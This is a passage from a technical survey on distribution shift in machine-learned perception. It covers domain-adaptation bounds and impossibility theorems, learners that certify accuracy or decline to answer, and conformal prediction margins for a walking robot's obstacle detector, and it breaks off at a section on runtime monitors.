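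Computing D requires only unlabelled images, because it compares two classifiers with each other rather than with the true labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) explains that estimating D amounts to training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The better it can separate them, the larger the divergence. With a finite number of images, the bound needs a further margin that grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images from each distribution, the margin in the survey's version of the bound is more than 20. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing.

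λ would remain unknown even with unlimited unlabelled images, because it includes a target error. In the pedestrian example, let H consist of the four possible rules: report the shape, report its absence, report always and report never. The source error is 20% and D is 24 points, the drop from 60% to 36%, whichever explanation is true. But λ is 48% under label shift and 37% under covariate shift. It is 20% if every shape in the new town is a pedestrian and there are no other pedestrians, and 80% in the opposite case. In these four cases, the bounds are 92%, 81%, 64% and more than 100%, while the true error rates are 28%, 17%, 0% and 100%. All four bounds are correct but too loose to be useful. Redko and colleagues call λ non-estimable and say that quantifying it usually requires at least some labelled target data.

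Some engineers try to lower the target error by making D small. They train the network so that its internal features have the same distribution on source and target images, while it still classifies the source images well. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which the network meets both aims and still fails on the target. They also prove that matching the features can itself cause errors when class frequencies differ between source and target. In the label-shift case above, for example, pedestrians appear in 50% of the scenes in one town and 10% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both towns, the network reports a pedestrian in the same share q of the images in each. Its error rate in each town is at least the gap between q and the true share, so the two error rates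 add up to at least 40%, whatever q is.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed that neither a better analysis nor a better learning algorithm can simply remove the divergence term or λ from the bound. They considered any algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and outputs a classifier, and asked which of three assumptions would guarantee its success: covariate shift, a small divergence, and a small λ.

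The bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are enough together. The two theorems show that covariate shift can't replace either condition. The first assumes covariate shift and a small λ, and the second assumes covariate shift and a small divergence. In both cases, for every algorithm and every number of examples, there is a problem that satisfies the two assumptions and on which, with probability at least one half, the algorithm's classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

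The proof of the second theorem uses interleaved points. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with only odd numbers in the source and only even numbers in the target. Each classifier in H answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Two such classifiers disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so the divergence is only 0.2 percentage points. All the odd numbers are labeled "no". The even numbers may be all "no" or all "yes", and an algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it outputs, each answer on an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the classifier's two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

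Covariate shift holds in both cases, because it only requires that an input keep its label probabilities from source to target, and here no source input occurs in the target. The outcome doesn't depend on this complete separation. Ben-David and colleagues note that it stays the same if every number has a very small probability under both distributions. They add that real data are similar when possible inputs far outnumber examples, because the same input is then unlikely to appear in both samples, and almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. No two photographs of a street, for example, are identical pixel for pixel. In the pedestrian example, covariate shift did determine the error rate, but only because there were two kinds of image and the developer had seen both many times.

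The first theorem builds on an example that also shows a danger in reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, evenly spread in training, and the label is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. Each classifier answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The one that does best on the training data has its threshold at 0.7 and errs only on the top tenth of the inputs. In deployment, all the inputs come from that top tenth. If their labels are still "yes", this classifier is always wrong, while an algorithm that gives the top tenth of the training data more weight moves the threshold to 1 and is always right. If their labels have changed to "no", the reweighted classifier is always wrong and the original is always right. The training data and the unlabelled deployment data are the same in both cases. Both cases satisfy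 covariate shift if the training and deployment inputs are interleaved within the top tenth, as with the odd and even numbers.

### How many examples it would take

If covariate shift is a weak assumption because inputs rarely repeat, a large enough sample ought to make it useful. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) works out how large the sample must be, under assumptions that strongly favour the learner. It assumes that covariate shift holds and that every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. It also assumes that the learner knows a class of classifiers containing one that makes no errors on the target, and that this class has a VC dimension of 1, which is about as simple as a class can be.

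Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact form of the result. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled source examples and t the number of unlabelled target examples. For some class of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X| )

There are 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, possible images of 10 by 10 pixels in which each pixel is black or white. For an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 95%, ε and δ are both 0.05, so the factor in front of |X| is 0.8 and the square root is about 10^15. A learner with fewer examples than that has no such guarantee. Collecting that many at a million per second would take 32 years, and a camera image has far more than 100 pixels. The square root also appears in the birthday problem, where repeats among random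 draws from N equally likely possibilities become common only after about √N draws. Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which samples not much larger than this are enough, and in which most of the examples can be unlabelled, but collecting 10^15 examples would still be impractical.

### Are real shifts milder?

The obvious objection is that these are worst-case results. Every algorithm fails on some problem, but the problems used to prove this are artificial. The labels "pedestrian" and "post" don't alternate from one image to the next as even and odd numbers do. Images that look nearly alike usually have the same label, and a learner can exploit that. ATC's small errors on ImageNet variants and the linear trends in Miller and colleagues' experiments suggest that many real shifts are much more predictable than the worst case.

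The objection is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts of failure. It is weaker against the pedestrian example, where label shift and covariate shift are both ordinary and mild, yet the choice between them changes the error rate from 17% to 28%. The failures in experiments do not look contrived either. ATC's large errors came from unfamiliar kinds of object, and Miller and colleagues' linear trend did not hold at a new hospital.

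Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, start from a probability distribution over the possible problems instead of considering the worst one. They prove that any learner's risk has a lower limit, set by how uncertain the target labels remain after it has seen its data. In the pedestrian example, suppose label shift and covariate shift are equally likely beforehand. The unlabelled images fit both equally well, so they stay equally likely afterwards, and an image with the shape has a probability of exactly 50% of showing a pedestrian. The lowest average error rate any classifier can achieve is then 22.5%, compared with 13.5% if it were known which shift had occurred. Not knowing the shift therefore adds nine percentage points to the error rate, even on average.

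A guarantee becomes possible if we assume that similar images have similar labels. Ben-David describes one for the nearest-neighbour method. It requires that labels rarely change between nearby inputs, that no region be much rarer in the source than in the target, and that covariate shift hold. But for inputs described by d numbers, one term of the error bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of labelled examples. With 100 grey-scale pixels, halving that term takes 2^101 times as many examples. Real images probably vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which would make the true requirement much smaller, but this is another assumption that would need support for the images in question.

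The claim that real shifts are mild is about the deployment distribution, and unlabelled images alone cannot establish it. Past experience can make it probable for familiar types of shift, but that experience is weak evidence about a particular detector in a particular town, because the effect of a new place varies so much.

### What remains possible

The theorems apply to methods without labelled data from deployment, and a few labels can make a large difference. If the developer knows that either label shift or covariate shift has occurred, labelling 20 images that contain the upright shape is usually enough to tell which. On average, 5 of the 20 would show pedestrians under label shift and 15 under covariate shift, and going with the majority would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Without any such knowledge, the developer can label about 600 randomly chosen images and conclude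 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the true error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. The labels cover only the conditions in which the images were collected, so they give no guarantee for next winter or another town.

For conditions that nobody has sampled yet, a guarantee needs an assumption. Ben-David gives a simple one. If covariate shift holds, and every input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target, then

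target error ≤ source error / C

This applies to any fixed classifier and needs no target data. It cannot practically be checked for individual images, but an engineer can apply it to kinds of scene if the detector's error rate within each kind stays the same. In the earlier northern winter example, night scenes made up 5% of the test and 60% of winter driving, so C is 1/12. The test error rate of 2% then gives a bound of 24%, compared with a true winter rate of 13%. If the engineers had included 30% night scenes in the test, they would have measured an error rate of 7%, C would have been 1/2, and the bound would have been 14%.

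This bound is useful because the people responsible can examine its assumptions. They can look up how much winter driving happens in the dark and limit the operational design domain so that the share of night driving never exceeds 60%. It is harder to establish whether night scenes in the new country are as difficult as those in the test, and snow or different street lighting could make that assumption false. A monitor may catch some of these changes, but only those that affect what it measures. Another option is to let the detector decline to answer on unfamiliar images, which reduces its availability.

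According to Ben-David and colleagues, such an assumption should be mathematically precise and strong enough to imply a guarantee, and an expert in the application should be able to judge whether, and to what extent, it holds. In 2010 they had the impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met these requirements. For example, the assumption that λ is small is precise and helps to imply a guarantee, but an expert on road traffic could not judge whether it holds. The same expert could check an assumed limit on the share of night driving.

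## Learning algorithms that certify accuracy or decline

The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must output a classifier whatever data they receive. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the algorithm decline instead. It receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment, and runs a test on them. It then either rejects the deployment data as a whole or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two requirements:

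- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε in deployment.
- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

This form of soundness assumes that some classifier in a known class makes no errors in training or deployment, but it assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, which may come from any town or weather. Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects, but it guarantees little availability because it applies only when the training and deployment inputs have exactly the same distribution. The algorithm may therefore reject a harmless shift.

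### A test for halfspaces

A halfspace is a linear classifier that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of the features exceeds some threshold, which need not be zero. Suppose the true rule is a halfspace with an unknown threshold and unknown weights whose squares sum to 1, and the training features are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. Then their weighted sum also follows a standard normal distribution.

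The difficult case is one in which nearly all the training labels are the same. Say the engineers have 95,000 training examples, all labelled "no". By the zero-failure rule, "yes" has a probability below about one in 31,600, with 95% confidence, so the threshold must lie at least four standard deviations above the mean. The rule "always no" is nearly perfect on such inputs. But the data contain no hint of which features lead to a "yes", and the deployment inputs might lie mostly on that side. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

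1. Multiply the features together in every combination of up to k factors, with repeats allowed, and average each product over the deployment inputs. These averages are the moments.
2. Compare each moment with its known value under the standard normal distribution, and reject if any of them differs by more than a small tolerance.
3. Otherwise accept, and output "always no".

The case k = 4 shows why this works. The fourth power of the weighted total is a sum of products of four features, so the moments determine its average. Under the standard normal distribution that average is 3, whatever the weights are. If a share p of the deployment inputs had a total above 4, those inputs would contribute at least 4⁴ × p = 256p to the average. So p is at most 3/256, and "always no" is wrong on at most about 1.2% of the deployment inputs. With products of up to two features the bound would be 6.3%, and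 with up to six it would be 0.4%. The tolerance and the limited number of deployment inputs add a margin to each figure.

When both labels are common, the training data closely determine the weights and the threshold, and Klivans and colleagues use a different test. For each deployment input, the algorithm checks whether all the halfspaces close to the fitted one assign it the same label. It rejects the data if they disagree on too many inputs. Suppose there are two features, the boundary passes through the origin, and the training data fix its direction to within one degree either way. These halfspaces can then disagree only in two wedges of two degrees each, which hold 1.1% of the training distribution. The algorithm rejects if 15% of the deployment inputs fall in the wedges, but if 2% do, it accepts, and the classifier errs on at most 2% of all deployment inputs.

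### What the certificate assumes about labels

Both tests examine only inputs. The deployment labels are assumed to follow the same halfspace as the training labels, which excludes most conditional shifts. If no classifier is right on both training and deployment data, the guarantee has to include λ, the joint error from the domain-adaptation bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that deployment error is at most 32λ + ε for the general version of moment matching.

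This is why the result doesn't contradict the theorems of Ben-David and colleagues. In the example behind their first theorem, all the deployment inputs came from the top tenth of the training range, and an algorithm that is allowed to decline can reject them. In the example with odd and even numbers, no threshold classifier can distinguish the deployment inputs from the training inputs, so a test may well accept them. But if the odd numbers are all "no" and the even ones all "yes", λ is 100%, and a certificate that includes λ permits any error rate.

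Klivans and colleagues also prove that no better test could remove λ. Suppose the deployment inputs have exactly the training distribution, and their labels either all follow the training rule or are all the opposite. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. In the first, it must accept to satisfy completeness and output an accurate classifier to satisfy soundness. It therefore also accepts in the second, with a classifier that is nearly always wrong. This example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but a milder version is easy to imagine. Suppose the ambiguous blur at the kerb appears in 3% of the images in two towns, and is always a person in one and always a post in the other. Every classifier misjudges each blur in one of the towns, so the test would still accept even though λ is at least 3% and 32λ is at least 96%.

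Later work reduced the factor of 32. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard guarantee as opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any classifier in the class achieves. When the distribution doesn't shift, λ is twice opt, so the guarantee becomes 3 × opt + ε. If the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs, the certified error bound is about 15%, although an ordinary test would give a bound near 5%.

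Stavropoulos removes the separate opt term by changing what the algorithm aims for. Its classifier h must satisfy, for every classifier f in the class,

rate at which h and f disagree in deployment ≤ training error of f + ε

Checking this requires no deployment labels. If f is the classifier that achieves λ, the deployment error of h is then at most λ + ε, by the reasoning behind the domain-adaptation bound. In the example without a shift, the bound falls from 15% to 10%. But the bound still includes λ, and engineers have to argue from what they know about the two places that λ is small.

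### From halfspaces to neural networks

Camera images are much larger than the inputs in the halfspace example. An input with 100 features has 4.6 million moments of up to four factors, and an image with a million pixels has about 4 × 10²². For some richer classes, no efficient test exists even under a normal training distribution. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning convex regions in this way takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples once the number of features d is large. With 1,000 features, this minimum is about a trillion examples.

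*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this type for neural networks. The networks output a number, such as a distance, and the guarantee is again opt + λ + ε, with root-mean-square error in place of the error rate. The algorithm builds a compact set of features from the training and deployment inputs together, instead of listing all the moments, and checks that these features vary in nearly the same way in both sets of inputs.

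For networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions), the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the required precision, provided the training inputs are bounded and hypercontractive. Hypercontractive roughly means that no polynomial of the inputs has rare values far above its typical size. This property ensures that the test accepts when there is no shift, so losing it would reduce availability. Other results cover deeper networks, and training inputs that are unbounded but very rarely extreme. The deployment inputs may again be anything, but the deployment labels must not be too extreme, since a few enormous values could dominate the squared error. A distance estimator with a limited range would meet that condition.

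Bounded inputs such as pixel values help, but the running time still grows very quickly with the number of layers. For networks whose activations only have to avoid steep jumps, the running time on bounded inputs contains the factor 2^(k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε), up to constants and logarithms, where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers. With ten neurons, three layers and an ε of 0.1, this factor is about 2^1,265, and the ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained have 50 layers.

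Using a richer class of networks also involves a tradeoff that faster computers would not remove. A richer class is more likely to contain a network that is right in both towns, which makes λ small. But it also contains more networks that fit the training data and give different outputs for the new images, so a test is more likely to reject.

### Declining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole town because some of its images are unfamiliar wastes the detector's accuracy on the rest. An earlier model, from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, declines on single inputs. The learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to answer. The training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q may differ arbitrarily, but the correct label of each input must stay the same,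 and the true rule must belong to a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

share of P rejected + share of Q answered wrongly ≤ ε

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h in the ordinary way. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. The true rule is a candidate in this search because it agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs. If h were still wrong on many of the accepted deployment inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would have continued.

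The guarantee limits rejections only under the training distribution. In deployment, the share of rejected inputs is at most the training share plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any input set's probability under P and under Q. In the northern winter example, night scenes rise from 5% to 60%, so with ε at 1% this bound is 56% of the winter images. A tighter bound of 12% holds because no kind of scene is more than 12 times as common in winter as in training. But if snow never occurred in training and appears in 30% of the winter images, the learner may reject all of the snowy ones.

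Achieving the same precision also requires more data when the inputs shift. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples, ε shrinks as √(d/n) instead of d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable. With d = 100 and a million examples, these rates give 1% instead of 0.01%. If even the best rule errs on a share η of the inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

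"Beyond Perturbations" reports a small experiment in which a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the training labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals. The paper warns against using the method where it would reject some groups of people more often than others, and favors collecting more varied training data in those cases. An example would be a pedestrian detector that declines to classify mainly when the pedestrian is in a wheelchair.

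The two ways of declining are closely related. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) accepts or rejects a whole dataset according to how many single inputs its selector rejects. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) converts any learner that rejects whole datasets into one that rejects single inputs. Each rejection of a dataset shows that the learner can distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs, and the conversion uses such rejections repeatedly to find the regions where deployment inputs are far more common. Earlier hardness results for learners that reject single inputs therefore also apply to learners that reject whole datasets. An efficient learner of either type for halfspaces that works under every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem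 in learning theory. The halfspace test's assumption of a normal distribution is therefore hard to remove, and street images do not satisfy it.

### Certifying an existing model

Engineers who already have a large network can certify its answers without any theory of its class. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a gate that returns the model's answer only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold. They fix the model, the score and a sequence of candidate thresholds, then draw fresh labelled examples. At each threshold, starting from a planned one, they count the errors among the answered examples and use an exact binomial test to check whether the error rate is below the target. They lower the threshold until a test fails and keep the last threshold that passed. If no threshold passes, the gate never answers.

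They can also certify several groups separately, such as different kinds of request, by dividing the permitted probability of a false certificate among them. Suppose the target is 90% correct answers, the permitted probability of a false certificate is 5% and the true error rate is also 5%. For an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate, a single group needs 179 answered examples, and each of fifty groups needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the permitted 10%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. In one of their image tests, which used a skin-lesion classifier with 86% accuracy, the certified gate answered 52% of cases at the 90% target.

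These certificates hold only for the distribution that supplied the labelled examples. Priye and colleagues tested the effect of a shift on CLINC, a collection of written requests to a digital assistant, so their results concern language, not perception. The model sorts requests by purpose, but some requests fit none of the purposes it knows. When the researchers raised the share of these out-of-scope requests from about 6% to 30%, a label shift, the share of correct answers from the old gate fell to 75.3%. They also created a conditional shift by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

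| Shift | Repair | Correct among answered | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% | New labels from deployment | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% | New labels from deployment | No certificate | 0% |

Reweighting with the true proportions restored the 90% target, but the gate then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated proportions, which are usually all an engineer would have, the gate answered more requests but missed the target. Reweighting cannot correct the conditional shift, but new labels helped. At 10% they led the gate to stop answering, which is the right response when no threshold passes.

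Someone still has to notice when new labels are needed. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic and looked for a change at 40 checkpoints. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Such a shift adds two or three errors to every hundred labelled answers, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Until the monitor raises an alarm, the gate keeps answering under the old certificate.

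## A walking robot with calibrated obstacle detection

When a detector's answer is uncertain, it can give a vaguer answer instead of none. If an obstacle detector draws a large enough box around a chair, a robot that stays outside the box will not hit the chair, even if the box fits badly. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2024) worked out how large the boxes must be for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms containing chairs. The robot finds the chairs with 3DETR, an existing neural network that turns depth camera measurements into boxes around objects. The method leaves the network unchanged and enlarges all its boxes by one fixed margin, calculated using conformal prediction.

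### Choosing the margin

Conformal prediction uses the errors on past cases to set a margin for the next one. It needs calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training, and a score for each case that grows with the size of the error. Here a case is a room, and its score is the smallest margin that would make the boxes cover every visible part of the chairs. Engineers sort the scores and use one near the top of the ranking as the margin in all new rooms. For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate ε, they take the score with rank

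k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 400 rooms and a permitted miss rate of 10%, 401 × 0.9 is 360.9, so the margin is the 361st smallest score. Suppose the rooms are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the 400 old rooms and the new one wouldn't change their joint probability. The new room's score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The margin is large enough if the new score takes one of the first 361 places, which has a probability of 361/401, or just over 90%. The guarantee is distribution-free because the proof doesn't depend on any property of the network or the furniture. With fewer than nine rooms, however, the rank exceeds the number of scores, and only an infinite margin would provide the guarantee.

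The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration rooms, but engineers usually calibrate once and keep the margin. If they happen to draw easy rooms, the margin will be too small in every later room. Using the 361st score gives a true miss rate of about 14% or more in one calibration out of a hundred, calculated exactly for independent rooms. Mei and colleagues therefore choose a higher rank, so that the miss rate stays within the limit with 99% confidence. For a limit of 10% and 400 rooms, this would be the 374th score.

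The experiments allow a miss rate of 15%, which would be far too high for a car. Showing a much lower rate takes many more rooms. Even if the engineers used the largest of the 400 scores, the zero-failure rule would only show a miss rate below about 1.2% at 99% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 46,000 rooms.

### How the detector changes what the robot sees

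The robot's position determines what its camera sees, and the detector's output influences where the robot goes next. Suppose engineers let the robot walk through 400 rooms with the original boxes, record the errors along its path and calculate a margin from them. When this margin is added to the boxes, the robot makes wider detours and sees the chairs from angles and distances that were rare in the recordings. The margin may then be too small, even though the rooms have not changed. If the engineers recorded the errors again with the larger boxes, they would get a different margin, which would change the robot's paths again. This is closed-loop shift, a distribution shift that the system causes by acting on its own output.

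Mei and colleagues remove the problem by scoring each room at its worst position. They place the simulated robot at 400 fixed positions in the room, find the margin that the boxes need at each, and take the largest. That margin is enough at all 400 positions, so the robot's route among them doesn't matter. Engineers could replace the route planner without recalibrating if the new one used the same positions.

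The worst-case score also allows the robot to combine views safely. The robot treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied, so the large boxes shrink quickly as it walks. But if a single view cuts off a chair leg, the leg disappears from the map for good. If each view independently had a 15% chance of such an error, ten views would have about an 80% chance of at least one. A guarantee about the average view would therefore be of little use.

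For a permitted miss rate of 15%, the worst-case method gave a margin of 0.75 m, compared with 0.05 m when averaging over positions. With 0.75 m added on each side, a chair half a metre wide gets a box at least two metres wide. The method also uses labelled data inefficiently. Sampling 400 positions in each of 400 rooms gives 160,000 views but only 400 scores, because each room counts as one case. Strictly, the guarantee covers only the sampled positions, since checking every possible position would be infeasible.

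A correct map prevents collisions only if the planner keeps the robot in space known to be free and always leaves it room to stop. Any part of the room the robot has not seen counts as unknown and is off limits. The obstacles must also stand still, so the argument would not cover a person walking through the room.

### Tests in simulated and real rooms

The simulated rooms measured 8 by 8 metres and contained one to five chairs, modelled on real furniture. The robot had to reach a goal about 7 metres away. Mei and colleagues compared their method with three baselines: the original 3DETR, a version trained further on 100 similar rooms, and 3DETR with the margin averaged over positions. With their worst-case margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new rooms but reached the goal slightly less often than with the baselines. With the averaged margin, the miss rate exceeded the permitted level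 at every setting they tried.

The robot had no collisions in 100 rooms, so by the zero-failure rule its collision rate is below 3% at 95% confidence, well within the permitted 15%. One reason for the gap is that the permitted rate includes every room with a detection error at any sampled position, and the robot may never visit that position or walk into the part of the chair that the detector missed.

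The loss in task completion depends heavily on how the detector describes obstacles. Its boxes are parallel to the walls, so they fit angled chairs poorly. In a second simulation with such chairs and about twice as many positions, the margin rose to 1.10 m and the robot could get stuck between the enlarged boxes. The version that Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) presented at the Conference on Robot Learning used only boxes, but a longer version from April 2025 adds a network that estimates the distance from each point to the nearest surface. The robot treats a point as occupied if this estimate is below a threshold, which conformal prediction sets in place of the margin. The permitted miss rate is still 15%, but the occupied region follows the shape of the chair. The robot again had no collisions, and it reached its goal far more often than with boxes. The paper reports this gain as 46% in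 its abstract and 40% in its results.

For the physical trials, Mei and colleagues used the boxes and the 0.73 m margin from simulation. The robot crossed 30 arrangements of real chairs at about 0.4 metres per second, once with each method. It collided in 10% of the arrangements with the worst-case margin and in 50% with the averaged one. The paper calls this a 40% improvement in safety, so its percentages appear to be percentage-point differences. Some passages between chairs were about 1.8 m wide, which left the robot only 0.4 m of free space once the boxes were enlarged.

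They then raised the speed to about 1.5 metres per second and used 15 new arrangements. With the larger, worst-case margin, the robot collided in 20% of them and reached the goal in 53.3%. With the averaged margin, it collided in 66.7% and reached the goal in 33.3%. The larger margin improved both safety and task completion, because a collision also keeps the robot from reaching the goal. But in about a quarter of these trials with the larger margin, the robot seems to have neither collided nor reached the goal.

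The 20% collision rate is above the permitted 15%, but this is weak evidence against the guarantee. If the true rate were exactly 15%, three or more collisions in 15 trials would occur about 40% of the time. The slower trials don't confirm the guarantee either, since from three collisions in 30 trials we can conclude only that the rate is below about 24%, at 95% confidence. The evidence for a difference between the two margins is much clearer than the evidence on whether the 15% limit holds.

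### When new rooms differ from the calibration rooms

The guarantee assumes that the new rooms are exchangeable with the calibration rooms. Mei and colleagues support this assumption by using models of real furniture and a depth camera, whose measurements differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Yet their physical trials did not strictly satisfy the assumption. The calibration rooms contained one to five chairs, while the real rooms contained four to eight, and all the rooms in the fast trials contained six. Some real rooms were also made deliberately difficult, with clustered chairs and hidden goals. The trials are therefore better evidence of how the method performs under a moderate shift than of whether the theorem holds in practice. Nothing in the method checks the assumption, so under a large shift the robot would keep adding the same 0.73 m and walking.

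In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) bound how much such a shift can reduce coverage. Coverage here means the probability that the conformal answer contains the true one, not availability. For the robot, it is the probability that the margin is large enough. In the simplest case, all the calibration rooms come from one distribution and the new room comes from another. Coverage then falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For example, if 10% of the new rooms contain glass tables, which never occurred in calibration, and the other rooms are as before, the distance is 10 percentage points, so 90% coverage can fall no lower than 80%.

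The bound also holds if one measures the distance between the distributions of the scores instead of the rooms, and that distance can be much smaller. New wallpaper changes the rooms but not the errors of a detector that uses only depth, so coverage stays the same. Glass tables may change the errors a lot. Before deployment, engineers can only argue that this distance is small, because measuring it requires scores from the new rooms, and computing those scores requires knowing where the obstacles are.

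Barber and colleagues also show how to limit the loss when conditions drift slowly, by giving recent cases more weight. Before seeing the data, the engineers assign each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and they take a weighted ranking of the scores. Then

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where dᵢ is how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when case i and the new case trade places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two. Suppose this distance is 0.1 points for the latest of 400 rooms and grows by 0.1 points for each earlier one. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 40 points. If each room counts 5% less than the one after it, the bound is 3.8 points. The weights then add up to only 19, so the margin depends on far fewer rooms and becomes less stable. On records of electricity use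 in Australia, the weighted method kept coverage near its target of 90% through a long period in which the ordinary method fell far below it.

If engineers know exactly how the mix of rooms will change, they can correct for it with an earlier method by Tibshirani and others, which Barber and colleagues describe. For covariate shift, it weights each calibration case by how common its input is in deployment relative to calibration. If cluttered rooms make up half of the calibration set and 80% of customers' homes, each cluttered room gets a weight of 1.6 and each of the others 0.4. This restores the full guarantee if covariate shift holds and the weights are right, but nobody knows the right weights for raw camera images.

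A weaker assumption is that the shift stays within a known limit. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets that keep almost exactly the chosen coverage for every distribution within a given divergence of the original one. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) describes this limit as applying to the distribution of the scores, so the inputs may change by more. The limit can be measured in total variation distance, among other measures. If the shift can lower coverage by at most 5 percentage points, the engineers aim for 95% to keep 90%, and use the 381st of 400 scores instead of the 361st. If it can lower coverage by 10 points, they would have to aim for 100%, and no finite margin is enough.

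The limit is hard to choose. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the likely size of future shifts from data, and tested their method on datasets that include Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. But data from a robot that has only encountered different arrangements of chairs provide no evidence about how much its errors would grow in a room with glass tables.

### What the average leaves open

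Even without any shift, the guarantee applies to the average over rooms, not to the particular room the robot is in. Suppose a manufacturer sells the robot to 1,000 households whose homes are exchangeable with the calibration rooms. A miss rate of 15% allows the detector to miss part of an obstacle from some position in about 150 of those homes. As long as the furniture stays where it is, the same homes are likely to have the problem every day.

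The owners would prefer a guarantee of at least 90% for each kind of room, however rare. A theorem by Vovk, which Barber and others later extended, rules this out unless one assumes something about the distribution or accepts useless answers. The argument resembles the earlier proof that unlabelled images cannot determine an error rate. If a group of nearly identical rooms makes up one room in a million, the chance that any of them is among the 400 calibration rooms is at most 0.04%. If these rooms need a margin of u metres, the calibration data almost never contain any information about u, so a method gives them practically the same margin whether u is 0.1, 10 or 1,000. To be large enough 90% of the time for every possible u, the margin would have to be infinite in almost 90% of calibrations. The robot would then treat the whole room as occupied and stand still.

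Engineers can still get guarantees for groups of rooms that are common enough to sample. If they divide the 400 rooms into ten groups of 40, such as by the number and type of obstacles, they can use the 37th smallest score in each group as its margin. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, much as Priye and colleagues certified groups of requests separately. Cluttered rooms get larger boxes, and the robot can move more freely in the others. Barber and colleagues mention a related method that gives more weight to calibration cases similar to the new one, which makes the coverage approximately local. Both approaches require someone to know which differences between rooms matter. If 5% of all rooms contain a glass table and nobody has put them in a separate group, the detector could fail in every one of them and still meet a 10% limit on failures across all rooms.

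## Runtime monitors on a runway detector

The walking robot's calibration method never checks whether a new room resembles the calibration rooms. A runtime monitor can make such a check while the system is in use. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues from the company Thales and the French research institutes LAAS-CNRS and ONERA tested three monitors on a neural network. The network finds the runway in images taken during landing, so that a computer can work out the aircraft's position. The team measured how many of the network's errors each monitor caught and how many good outputs it rejected.

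### Three kinds of monitor

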